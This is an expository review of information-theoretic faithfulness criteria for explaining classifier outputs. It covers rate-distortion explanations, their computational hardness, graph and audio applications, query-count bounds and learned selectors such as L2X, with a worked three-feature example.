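# Faithfulness criteria for information-theoretic explanations of model behaviour

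## What is explained, and what faithfulness means

A machine-learning classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and returns a probability for each of several classes. Most classifiers have too many parameters for anyone to follow the calculation by hand, so researchers have developed methods that explain one output at a time. Many of these methods search for the smallest part of the input, or the least information about it, that preserves the output. In a film review, that part might be four words out of two hundred. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, gives exact meanings to "least information" and "preserves".

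People act on such explanations. A doctor may use one to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may use one to look for the irrelevant feature that caused a mistake. Lenders in the United States who refuse someone credit have to state their principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the official reading of the rule requires those reasons to match the factors that the lender's system actually scored. This kind of accuracy about the model is usually called faithfulness, and it has turned out to be hard to define.

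### Features, selections and explanations

An input x = (x₁, …, x_d) consists of d features, such as pixels or words. The classifier assigns a probability p(y | x) to each class y. A selection records which features an explanation keeps, usually as a mask of ones and zeros. For example, the mask [0, 1, 1] keeps only the second and third of three features. An explanation method maps each input to a selection, and it may select different features for different inputs.

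In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define an explanation as the pair of a mask and the values of the features it keeps. The values alone would be ambiguous, since a healthy patient can have a heart rate above 110 but a body temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal. However, the mask also shows which features were chosen, and that choice can itself reveal the label, a problem they call encoding.

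### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a random variable Y measures how uncertain Y is before anyone observes it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits. (Some papers use natural logarithms instead, in which case 1 bit becomes 0.693 "nats".)

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known:

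H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y | X = x)

Suppose X is a fair coin toss. If X is heads, Y is 1, and if X is tails, a second fair toss determines Y. Once X is known, the remaining uncertainty about Y is 0 bits for heads and 1 bit for tails, so the average, H(Y|X), is 0.5 bits.

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

In the coin game Y equals 1 with probability 0.75, which makes H(Y) 0.811 bits and I(X;Y) 0.311 bits.

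Mutual information is never negative, so learning X cannot increase uncertainty about Y on average, but it can in a particular case. In the coin game, seeing tails raises uncertainty about Y from 0.811 bits to 1 bit. This matters for explanations because conditional entropy averages over many inputs, while a reader usually has one explanation of one output. A low conditional entropy is good evidence about a method across a population and weaker evidence about any single explanation it produced.

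In an explanation, X_S is the set of selected features and Y is the output. H(Y) does not depend on the selection, so the features with the highest mutual information with Y also leave the lowest conditional entropy, H(Y | X_S). *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) turned this into an explanation method. The user fixes the number of features, and the method trains a selector to pick that many for each input, with as much information as possible about the model's response.

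### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce fluent, sensible reasons, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to what the classifier computes.

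Their worst case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. An implausible explanation would have made the judge suspicious.

Better user performance is a good reason to deploy a system, but it is not evidence that the system's explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users quickly do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted content words accompany correct answers. Yet every highlight is false as an account of the model.

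They therefore argue that human ratings should stay out of faithfulness tests, since people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They would also exclude human-provided correct answers, because a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and comparison with the correct answer rewards explanations of what the model should have done. They apply the same rules to models that their designers call interpretable by construction. Researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers by which many language models weigh one word against another, as a built-in explanation until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on that.

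### Why no definition has stuck

Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature of 2020, and Puli and colleagues wrote in 2024 that none existed. Part of the difficulty is that nobody has an independent record of a large model's "reasoning" to hold an explanation against. Researchers therefore test for things that they expect to be true of a faithful explanation, and those expectations rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three:

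- Two models that make the same predictions use the same reasoning.
- A model that gives similar outputs on similar inputs reasons similarly about them.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

None of these is safe to assume. A lookup table and a formula can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. Contributions stop being independent when one feature changes what another means, which is common in language.

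Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation, so a critic can always find an input where it diverges from the model. They called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and asked for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, offer such a measure, in two parts. Suppose a classifier labels a landscape photograph "savannah" and the explanation is the property "contains a zebra". The first part, consistency, is the probability that another photograph with the same explanation gets the same label. The second part is the probability that any photograph containing a zebra gets that label, even if the method would explain it by a different property, such as "contains a baobab tree". For explanations made of selected features and their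 values, other work calls this second probability precision.

Both probabilities depend on which photographs the model receives. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be acceptable in North America but is a serious omission in Australia. The same explanation of the same model can therefore be more faithful in one place than in another, and an auditor may have to repeat the measurement whenever the system is used somewhere new.

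Guaranteeing which words the predictor receives does not ensure that readers will understand the decision correctly either. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examine systems in which one component selects words and a second makes the prediction from those words alone. Researchers had considered the selected words a faithful explanation because the predictor provably received nothing else. But the first component can determine an answer from one passage, then pass on a different passage that leads the predictor to the same answer. The selected words still meet the definition of faithfulness, yet a reader who takes them as the basis for the decision is mistaken. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the requirement of faithfulness is "vague and incomplete" unless it accounts for how readers will interpret an explanation.

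Shanklin and colleagues go further, arguing that a general demand for accuracy does not specify what an explanation asserts. Highlighting a set of words can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they suffice to support it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, and these common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They see this as a difference in what is being tested, not as a sign that either criterion measures the true quantity badly. Someone therefore has to decide what the explanation asserts, based on its purpose, before there is anything definite to test.

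This seems right, at least for explanations that score or select features, which are the only ones the argument covers. It also points to an advantage of the information-theoretic approach. The claim there is fairly definite, since it specifies how much uncertainty about the output remains once the selected features are known, but the word "output" is a problem.

### Explaining the data and explaining the model

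*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) defines the ideal selection S as the smallest one for which

F(y | x_S) = F(y | x)

The equation means that the selected features predict y exactly as well as the whole input does. It identifies features that predict the true label if F is the distribution the data came from, or the model's own output if F is a trained model.

Both aims are reasonable. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) contrast a bank with a cancer laboratory. An applicant refused by the bank wants to know about the bank's particular model, including its errors. A biologist looking for genes that govern the response to a drug has little interest in any one model and uses it only to learn about the disease.

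*Explaining by Removing* (2020) writes the two questions as two mutual informations: I(Y;X_S), where Y is the true label, and I(Z;X_S), where Z is a class drawn at random from the model's output probabilities. The two are equal if the model is optimal, with output probabilities that match the true ones exactly. Training brings models closer to this optimum but doesn't reach it, so the two quantities can differ wherever the model is wrong, which is often where people most want an explanation.

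Explaining a model requires outputs from that model. In the procedure Puli and colleagues describe, one draws inputs from the data as usual, discards the true labels, runs the model on each input, and draws a label from the probabilities it returns. Every formula above then applies unchanged to the resulting pairs. Puli and colleagues remark that the literature often blends the two questions.

A low conditional entropy of the true label cannot by itself show that an explanation is faithful to a model, because the model does not enter the calculation. Suppose a blood test predicts death well in a hospital's records, so that the conditional entropy of the true outcome given the test result is low. That entropy is the same whether the hospital's model relies on the blood test, ignores it or returns random guesses.

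Drawing labels from the model is necessary, but a feature can still predict those labels when the model doesn't use it. If a model uses a patient's weight in kilograms and the dataset also lists it in pounds, the weight in pounds predicts the model's output equally well. Chen and colleagues showed a more realistic case in 2020, using American health survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then divided credit for its predictions among those features and body mass index. A credit-sharing method that preserved the correlations between features gave body mass index some credit, even though the model had no access to it. A version that broke those correlations gave it none.

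Which answer is better depends on the use. Credit for an excluded feature can be a valuable warning if, for example, the feature is a protected characteristic that the model has reconstructed from others, but it is of little help to a loan applicant. Chen and colleagues took a model of loan defaults and set up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the version that breaks correlations. The version that respects correlations did better in a test on gene data, where they simulated a drug response determined by 40 of 1,000 genes. It recovered more of the 40 from a sparse linear model.

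### A model with three features

A very small model is enough to work through most of the calculations by hand. It comes from Puli and colleagues. The input consists of three independent fair bits, a, b and c. If c = 1, the label Y equals a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, Y equals b with probability 0.9. The model outputs exactly these probabilities:

| c | Feature that determines the output | Its value | Probability that Y = 1 |
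|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | b | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | b | 0 | 0.1 |

Here c is a control feature, meaning that its value determines which of the other features determines the output. Puli and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, troponin, which is a blood marker of heart injury. For a patient with chest pain, cardiac imaging is the informative test for predicting death if the troponin level is abnormal, but the chest X-ray can be the informative test if the level is normal.

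The four rows are equally likely, so Y is 1 with probability 0.5 and H(Y) = 1 bit. Once all three bits are known, Y takes one value with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so H(Y|a,b,c) = 0.469 bits. This is the least uncertainty any explanation can leave, because no explanation can leave less than the whole input does.

The example is designed to avoid two complications. The bits are independent, so no feature can be credited through its correlation with another. The model's probabilities are also the true ones, so explaining the data and explaining the model give the same numbers. If the model instead output 0.5 for every input, the numbers would differ. The conditional entropy of the true label given a, b and c would still be 0.469 bits, but that of a label drawn from the model would be 1 bit.

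Before relying on an explanation of such a model, a user has to compute it, decide what replaces the removed features, and check for patterns the method itself created and whether the selection of features reveals the label. Scores based on conditional entropy come next. Explanations written in words need separate tests, and when tests disagree, someone has to choose between them.

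## Computing a rate-distortion explanation

One direct way to find the smallest part of an input that preserves the output is to keep some features, replace the others with random values, and measure how much the output changes. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) turned this into an optimisation problem in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* and called their approach Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE).

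### Distortion and rate

Take a model Φ that returns a score between 0 and 1 for one class, such as "dog", and one input x whose score needs explaining. RDE measures how well a selection S preserves the score in four steps:

1. Keep the features in S at their values in x.
2. Draw the other features at random from the filling distribution. Call the resulting input y.
3. Run the model on y and take half the squared difference between Φ(x) and Φ(y).
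4. Average this over the possible draws.

The average is the distortion:

D(S) = E[½(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²]

Keeping every feature gives zero distortion but explains nothing. The user therefore sets a tolerance ε, and the rate is the size of the smallest selection within it:

R(ε) = min{|S| : D(S) ≤ ε}

Both quantities depend on the filling distribution, which the user also has to choose.

The names come from Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression, where the rate is the number of bits per symbol a sender needs for the receiver to reconstruct a signal within a given average error. The link is only an analogy, because |S| counts features, not bits. A pixel adds one to the count even if its neighbours make its value completely predictable. The count also leaves out the information needed to specify which features are in S, about 78 bits for 10 features out of 1,000.

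A small selection with low distortion therefore does not bound the conditional entropy. However, D(S) has the advantage of being specific to the one input the reader wants explained.

### Distortion in the three-feature model

In the three-feature model, the control feature c determines whether the output depends on a or b. The input (a, b, c) = (1, 0, 1) has an output of 0.9, and fair coin tosses replace any removed bits. Macdonald and colleagues do not discuss this model, but their definition of distortion, half the expected squared change in the output, applies to it directly. The output either stays at 0.9 or falls to 0.1, so each distortion is half of 0.8², or 0.32, times the probability of a change.

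| Selection | Probability that the output changes | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 0.16 |
| a | 1/4 | 0.08 |
| b | 3/4 | 0.24 |
| c | 1/2 | 0.16 |
| a, b | 1/2 | 0.16 |
| a, c | 0 | 0 |
| b, c | 1/2 | 0.16 |
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 |

If the selection is {a}, the output changes only when the tosses set both b and c to 0, which happens a quarter of the time. Adding b to the selection holds b at 0, so the output changes whenever c comes up 0. This doubles the distortion to 0.16, which is no better than keeping nothing. A larger selection can therefore preserve the output less well than one of its subsets.

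With a tolerance of 0.1, the smallest acceptable selection is {a}. This omits c, even though a matters for this input only because c is 1. A reader would see "a = 1" and could not tell that the output sometimes depends on a different feature instead. A tolerance of 0.1 is looser than it may sound, because keeping no features gives a distortion of only 0.16. Any tolerance below 0.08 returns {a, c}, and any tolerance of 0.16 or more returns the empty selection. The definition does not specify which tolerance to use.

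The smallest selection is not always unique either. For the input (1, 1, 1), both {a, c} and {a, b} have zero distortion, the second because the output is 0.9 whatever the value of c.

### Why the smallest selection is hard to find

Three features allow eight selections, few enough to check by hand, but a thousand features allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰, too many to check one by one. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) shows that very probably no efficient method works in every case.

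They study the simplest case, in which every feature and the output are either 0 or 1 and the filling is uniform. They call S a δ-relevant set if

P(Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y_S = x_S) ≥ δ

A selection S is δ-relevant if its precision is at least δ under uniform filling. The squared difference between two binary outputs is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree, so D(S) is half the probability that the output changes. S is therefore δ-relevant exactly when D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2, and finding small δ-relevant sets is the same task as computing the rate.

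For any δ from ½ up to but not including 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the complexity class NP^PP. NP contains problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. PP contains problems such as deciding whether more than half of all settings of a formula's variables make it true, which seems to require counting the settings that do. NP^PP combines the two difficulties. Here the search is over sets of features, and checking each set means counting how many fillings preserve the output.

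The proof starts from a standard NP^PP-complete problem, which is to decide whether some setting of the first k variables of a formula makes it true for most settings of the rest. An explanation can only keep the value a variable has in x rather than choose one, so Wäldchen and colleagues give each of the k variables a duplicate. In x the original is 0 and the duplicate is 1, so choosing which one to keep amounts to choosing a value for the variable.

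The counting is less of an obstacle in practice, because random sampling works well for comparing a probability with δ unless the two are extremely close. If either answer is acceptable when the probability falls in a small gap below δ, the complexity drops to NP^BPP, though the search over selections remains. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly with a small chance of error.

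Macdonald and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a selection only a few times larger than necessary. Such an algorithm cannot even always get within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any α between 0 and 1. Keeping all d features is already within a factor of d. With 10,000 features and α = 0.1, the unattainable factor is nearly 4,000.

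Their proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a formula's variables makes it true. For a given formula, they build a classifier that outputs 1 if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the formula is true when several bits stand for each variable, and the variable counts as 1 exactly when all of its bits are 1. The second is that every bit in a long additional list is 1. The input to explain is all ones.

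If the formula has a solution, it is enough to keep the bits for each variable that the solution sets to 1. Filling the other bits at random almost always sets the remaining variables to 0, because several random bits are rarely all 1. If the formula has no solution, only the long list can produce an output of 1, and a selection has to keep nearly all of it. The list can be so long that even a very rough estimate of the smallest selection's size is enough to tell which case holds. A fast approximation algorithm would therefore solve satisfiability quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

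These are worst-case results about classifiers designed to be difficult. Trained networks may well be easier, but this isn't guaranteed for any particular network. In practice, a method can show that its selection preserves the output, up to sampling error, but usually can't show that the selection is the smallest one that does.

Later work has extended the problem to other models. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) states it for neural networks with discrete or continuous inputs and any filling distribution. The problem can be hard even for decision trees, which many people regard as easy to interpret. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), a polynomial-time algorithm can find a selection that guarantees a tree's output and from which no feature can be dropped. Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that the same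 task becomes NP-hard if the selection only has to preserve the output with a given probability. The three-feature model suggests why. When a selection guarantees the output, adding features cannot break the guarantee, so an algorithm can delete features one at a time until no deletion works. When the selection only has to preserve the output with a given probability, every single deletion may fail even though a much smaller selection would pass.

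### A version for gradient descent

Macdonald and colleagues turn to a heuristic. They give each feature a weight sᵢ between 0 and 1 and blend its original value with a random value nᵢ:

yᵢ = sᵢxᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)nᵢ

Gradient descent then looks for the weights that minimise

D(s) + λ‖s‖₁

where ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the weights and λ is the price of keeping a feature.

Each step of gradient descent needs the expected distortion, which splits into two parts:

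D(s) = ½(Φ(x) − E[Φ(y)])² + ½Var[Φ(y)]

So the mean and variance of the output are enough. Sampling can estimate both, but it may take too many samples for large inputs. Macdonald and colleagues instead use assumed density filtering, which passes a Gaussian distribution through the network layer by layer. A linear step turns one Gaussian into another with a known mean and covariance. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, so the result is no longer Gaussian, and the method replaces it with a Gaussian that has approximately the same mean and variance. One variant ignores correlations between activations within a layer, and the other tracks them with a low-rank approximation.

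Blending creates pixels that never occur in the original problem, such as one with a weight of 0.5, which is half image and half noise. The result is also a map of weights, and if a user applies a cut-off to turn it into a selection, the selection's distortion may differ from the one the optimiser computed.

Replacing the tolerance with a penalty λ for each kept feature can also change the answer. In the three-feature model at (1, 0, 1), the distortion plus the penalty is 0.16 for the empty selection, 0.08 + λ for {a}, and 2λ for {a, c}. The total is lowest for {a, c} when λ is below 0.08 and for the empty selection when λ is above 0.08. All three tie at exactly 0.08, so {a} is never the only minimum. The penalty thus avoids the answer {a}, which omits the control feature, but a slightly higher λ leaves no explanation at all.

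### The first image experiments

The 2019 experiments used two data sets, MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits) and STL-10 (colour photographs). The MNIST classifier was a small convolutional network with a test accuracy of 0.99. For STL-10, Macdonald and colleagues retrained VGG-16, a larger network, to an accuracy of 0.935. They set λ to 0.5 for the digits and 0.05 for the photographs after tuning on a single image from each data set. The filling was Gaussian, and they estimated its mean and variance (or a rank-30 approximation of its covariance) from the training images.

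They compared RDE with seven other methods, including LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad. The test starts with a random image and restores the original pixels in the order of their scores, most relevant first. If the ranking is good, the distortion falls quickly. They averaged the results over 50 images per data set, with 512 random fillings for each digit and 64 for each photograph.

On MNIST, distortion fell fastest for RDE. On STL-10, RDE also reduced distortion fastest while few pixels were in place, but it did not have the lowest distortion for every number of pixels. Macdonald and colleagues expected this because RDE produces sparse scores and does not try to rank the less relevant pixels.

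This test approximates the rate-distortion function, which RDE is designed to minimise and the other methods are not. RDE was therefore likely to do well, though the problem is hard enough that success wasn't guaranteed. The result is good evidence that the heuristic finds small selections with low distortion. Whether those selections are also better explanations depends on whether distortion under Gaussian noise is the right thing to measure. For an image of a six, RDE highlighted an area at the top that distinguishes sixes from zeros and eights, which is plausible but doesn't show that its selections are better explanations.

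### Sounds and radio maps

Individual pixels are often poor units for an explanation. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, let the user choose other units. They write the input as x = f(h), where h contains the components of some representation, such as the frequencies in a sound, and apply the mask to those components:

y = f(s ⊙ h + (1 − s) ⊙ v)

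Here v holds the random replacements and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The rate now counts components of h. In CartoonX, the version for images, these components are wavelet coefficients, which describe an image at several scales.

Kolek and colleagues describe three ways to find the mask. The first is the blended version above, with random samples instead of assumed density filtering. The second treats each mask entry as a biased coin and optimises the probability of keeping that component, so each component in the objective is either wholly kept or wholly replaced. The optimisation still needs a smooth approximation to the coin. The third, matching pursuit, starts from the empty mask and repeatedly adds the component that lowers distortion most. It has to test every remaining component at each step, so it suits inputs with few components or explanations that keep very few.

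For audio, they trained a classifier to recognise instruments in NSynth, a library of single notes. They represented each note by the magnitude (strength) and phase (position in the cycle) of each frequency. A second network filled in whatever the mask removed. The classifier's output for one guitar note depended strongly on frequencies between 30 and 60 hertz, where only the guitar samples had a particular slope in the spectrum. Some frequencies received high weights even though their magnitude was near zero, which suggests that the absence of a frequency can be evidence for an instrument.

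They also tested whether the classifier relies on magnitude or phase, using one mask entry for all of the magnitude and another for all of the phase, and optimising over all the notes of an instrument. For guitar, flute, reed and keyboard, the probability of keeping phase was at least 0.999, while the probability of keeping magnitude was at most 0.136. For strings, the probability was 0 for phase and 1 for magnitude. For bass, brass and voice, both probabilities were close to 1.

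Mallet instruments scored low for both magnitude (0.005) and phase (0.217). According to Kolek and colleagues, the distortion was so small relative to the penalty λ that removing nearly everything minimized the objective, as in the three-feature model when λ exceeds 0.08. The low scores therefore do not mean that the classifier ignores the sound of a mallet. Kolek and colleagues suggest that λ may need adjusting for different inputs. If so, comparing the size of two explanations computed at the same λ can be misleading.

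Kolek and colleagues' last example is a network that estimates radio signal strength across a city from the transmitter's location, some measurements, and a map with a few buildings missing. In one case, the network correctly drew the radio shadow of a building that was not on its map. It could have inferred the building from the measurements or from the pattern of surrounding buildings. Kolek and colleagues ran matching pursuit over whole buildings and single measurements, and found that the measurements inside the shadow had the most influence when a simpler model filled in the removed ones. When they filled in only 2.5% of the removed measurements and set the rest to zero, measurements just in front of the missing building also became influential. They treat the two ways of replacing measurements as addressing different questions about the same prediction.

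### Explaining graph networks

A graph neural network classifies a node, such as a paper in a citation network, from its own features and those of the nodes around it. An explanation therefore has to select nodes as well as features. Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *ZORRO*, adapt the rate-distortion approach to this setting. They score a selection by the probability that the predicted class stays the same under random filling, and call this RDT-Fidelity:

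F(S) = P(Φ(y) = Φ(x))

Φ returns a class here, so this is again precision, measured under the filling distribution. In the three-feature model at (1, 0, 1), if outputs above 0.5 count as class 1, the precision is 0.75 for {a}, 0.5 for {a, b} and 1 for {a, c}.

Funke and colleagues argue that checking an explanation against a single replacement value is not enough. In their example, a model assigns class 1 to a node if four numbers, one from each of four nodes, add up to at least zero. If zeros replace everything the explanation leaves out, the empty explanation preserves class 1 perfectly because the sum is zero. It no longer does so if the replacements can be negative.

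Their greedy algorithm, Zorro, starts with the node or feature that gives the highest fidelity. It then repeatedly tries the ten most promising nodes and the ten most promising features and adds the best one, until fidelity passes a threshold τ. Zorro estimates each fidelity from 100 fillings, drawing every replacement at random from the values that the feature takes in the data set.

The tests of Zorro used three citation networks, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, with four types of graph network and 300 nodes for each combination. With the threshold τ set to 0.98, Zorro's explanations had a fidelity of 0.96 or 0.97, probably falling slightly short because the search stops as soon as a noisy estimate exceeds τ. GNNExplainer, a widely used method that learns fractional weights, scored between 0.51 and 0.73. Two methods that rank features by the gradient of the output scored between 0.15 and 0.43,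 about the same as an empty explanation.

Funke and colleagues measure the size of an explanation by the entropy of its mask weights, scaled to sum to 1. For k equal weights, this is ln k. GNNExplainer's feature masks on Cora had an entropy of 7.27. Since Cora has 1,433 features and ln 1,433 is 7.27, the weights were spread almost evenly over all of them. Zorro's masks had an entropy of 2.69 for one of the network types, which corresponds to about 15 equally weighted features. Entropy is closer to information theory than a plain count of features, but it measures how concentrated the mask is, not how much information the kept features carry.

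Like RDE, Zorro did best on the score it optimises, so Funke and colleagues added other tests. In one, they retrained a network on Cora using only the features that Zorro selected most often. Ten features gave an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for all 1,433, and a hundred features lost less than 0.01. Because the network was retrained, this result shows that the features are informative about the data, but it is weaker evidence about what the original network used.

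They also tested Zorro on artificial graphs in which small house-shaped groups of nodes determine the correct labels. Zorro had the highest share of selected nodes in the right house, at 0.95 for τ = 0.85 and 0.90 for τ = 0.98. The best competing method, a gradient method, scored 0.89. However, on a network that had been trained for only one round and was still essentially random, the other gradient method scored 0.94, while Zorro scored 0. An explanation can therefore match the designer's answer without reflecting anything the network has learned. Zorro took 7 to 15 seconds per explanation, compared with about 0.01 seconds for the gradient methods.

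### How many queries an explanation needs

LIME and KernelSHAP mask features at random, run the model on the altered inputs, and fit a linear formula to the outputs that gives each feature a weight. Users usually limit the number of runs. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) ask for the minimum number of masked queries such methods need to recover an explanation.

They treat this as communication over a noisy channel, in which the true explanation is the message and every query delivers a little information about it. Suppose k of the d features have non-zero weights and every set of k is equally likely. Identifying the right set then takes

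H(S) = log₂ (d choose k)

bits. If a single query can supply at most C bits, T queries supply at most TC, so reliable recovery requires

T ≥ H(S)/C

Karakaya and Ercetin define the explanation rate as H(S)/T, in bits per query. This is a rate in Shannon's sense, unlike the count of features in RDE. They prove that if the explanation rate stays above C as the problem grows, the probability of a wrong answer approaches 1, whatever algorithm analyses the outputs.

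In the case worked out in most detail, the output is a weighted sum of the kept features plus Gaussian noise. Each query supplies ½log₂(1 + v/σ²) bits, where v is the variance of the weighted sum and σ² is the variance of the noise. If v is 100 times σ², that is about 3.3 bits. Finding 10 relevant features among 1,000 takes about 78 bits, so no method could do it reliably with fewer than 24 queries. Estimating a weight for every feature, as KernelSHAP does, takes more queries as features are added, at least in proportion to the number of features.

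Karakaya and Ercetin allow the choice of masks to depend on the hidden explanation, but one step in the proof of their bound fails in that case because the masks could themselves reveal the explanation. The bound holds for masks drawn at random beforehand, as in LIME and KernelSHAP. The information in a query also covers how large the weights are, and some of that doesn't help identify which features matter. Having enough bits in total is therefore necessary but may not be sufficient.

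Their first experiment had 12 features, of which 2 mattered, and a noise level of σ = 0.1. There are only 66 possible pairs, so they could check each one against the outputs. This exhaustive search went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding near the predicted number of queries. Lasso, the kind of sparse regression that LIME uses, needed more queries, and ordinary regression, which stands in for KernelSHAP, needed the most. For some query budgets, then, the outputs contain enough information to identify the right features, but the standard methods still miss them.

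A second experiment varied the resolution of the explanation. The "model" returned the total brightness of the face in a photograph of an astronaut, plus noise, so the correct explanation was known. With 800 queries, an explanation based on about 60 patches located the face, but one based on roughly 10,000 pixels did not. With 300 queries, explanations were accurate with well below 150 patches and deteriorated rapidly as the number approached 300. Karakaya and Ercetin attribute this to the information limit. But they used a regression that estimates a weight for every patch, which becomes unreliable anyway once there are as many patches as queries. The experiment with 12 features is better evidence for the limit because it included an exhaustive search.

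Real models are rarely linear. Karakaya and Ercetin treat the mismatch between the model and a linear fit as additional noise. In their simulations with strong interactions between features, both kinds of regression kept making errors even without any random noise. In the three-feature model at (1, 0, 1), with zeros in place of removed features, the output is 0.9 if the mask keeps both a and c and 0.1 otherwise. The best linear fit over all eight masks gives a and c a weight of 0.4 each and b a weight of 0. This identifies the right two features, but the fitted formula is off by 0.2 for every mask and does not show that a matters only when c is 1.

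The limit does not apply directly to RDE, because assumed density filtering uses the network's weights, which reveal far more than one output per query, and because RDE does not assume that a hidden linear explanation exists. Zorro, by contrast, uses only queries. The theorem doesn't cover it either, but Zorro probably faces a similar trade-off, since finer units mean more candidates to tell apart with the same number of runs.

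## Other methods that limit the information in an explanation

RDE solves a new optimisation problem for every input, and it counts features instead of measuring information. Other methods differ on one or both points. Learned-selector methods train a network to choose the features for any input. Information bottlenecks add noise inside the model and estimate in bits how much information gets through. Description-length methods count the bits needed to transmit a model's internal activations.

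### Learned selectors

L2X, the method from *Learning to Explain*, trains a selector to maximise I(X_S;Y) with k features per input, where Y is a class drawn from the model's output probabilities. Chen and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to choosing, for each input, the k features that allow the shortest message about the model's output. A code based on those features uses log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome with probability p.

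Take the three-feature model at (1, 0, 1), where the output is 0.9, and let k be 1. Someone who knows only that a = 1 would give Y = 1 a probability of 0.7, because Y follows a half the time and the unknown b otherwise. The average message then takes 0.9 log₂(1/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.3) = 0.637 bits. Knowing only c leaves 1 bit, and knowing only b leaves 1.615 bits, so a is the best single feature. With k = 2 the best choice is {a, c}, at 0.469 bits. (These figures assume that the choice of features reveals nothing by itself, which need not hold for a trained selector.)

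The difficulty lies in P(Y | x_S). Computing it means averaging the model's output over all inputs that share the selected values. Chen and colleagues use an approximation Q instead, together with a bound that takes three steps to derive. First, by definition,

I(X_S;Y) = H(Y) + E[log P(Y | X_S)]

Second, for any Q,

E[log P(Y | X_S)] − E[log Q(Y | X_S)] = E[KL(P‖Q)] ≥ 0

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only if they are identical. It follows that

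I(X_S;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log Q(Y | X_S)]

H(Y) is fixed, so L2X maximises the last term over both the selector and Q. Suppose the selector keeps c and whichever bit c makes relevant. These features carry 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about Y. If Q predicts 0.8 where the right probability is 0.9, encoding Y with Q takes 0.522 bits on average, and the bound is 1 − 0.522 = 0.478 bits. A poor Q can therefore make the selected features look less informative than they are, but not more.

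In L2X, Q is a second neural network that learns to predict the model's output from the input with every unselected feature set to zero. The model runs only on complete inputs, to supply the labels for training Q.

This avoids having the model process inputs full of zeros during training, but a high score only means that some network can predict the model's output from the selected features. For example, L2X may select a patient's weight in pounds even when the model uses the weight in kilograms. The second network can also detect which positions are zero, so the selector may learn to encode the label in its choice of features.

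Picking k features is a discrete step that blocks gradients, so L2X trains with a smooth approximation of it (the Gumbel-softmax trick). Once trained, the selector explains an input in a single pass, while LIME and KernelSHAP may need to run the model thousands of times.

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on artificial data in which the first feature determines which of the others matter, much as c does in the three-feature model. L2X ranked the relevant features better than five other methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP. They also trained a classifier of film reviews and used L2X to select ten words from each review. Given only those ten words, with zeros in place of the rest, the original classifier returned the same class as before for 90.8% of reviews. This is a better check than the training objective because it runs the model. However, the 90.8% is hard to judge because they report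 no figure for ten random words. Crowd workers who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of reviews, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

INVASE, a related method by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, also has a selector and a predictor. The difference is that it trains the predictor on the true labels. *Explaining by Removing* therefore treats the predictor itself as the model that INVASE explains. A third network, the baseline, predicts the labels from all the features. The objective for each input is to minimise

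KL(p(Y | x) ‖ p(Y | x_S)) + λ|S|

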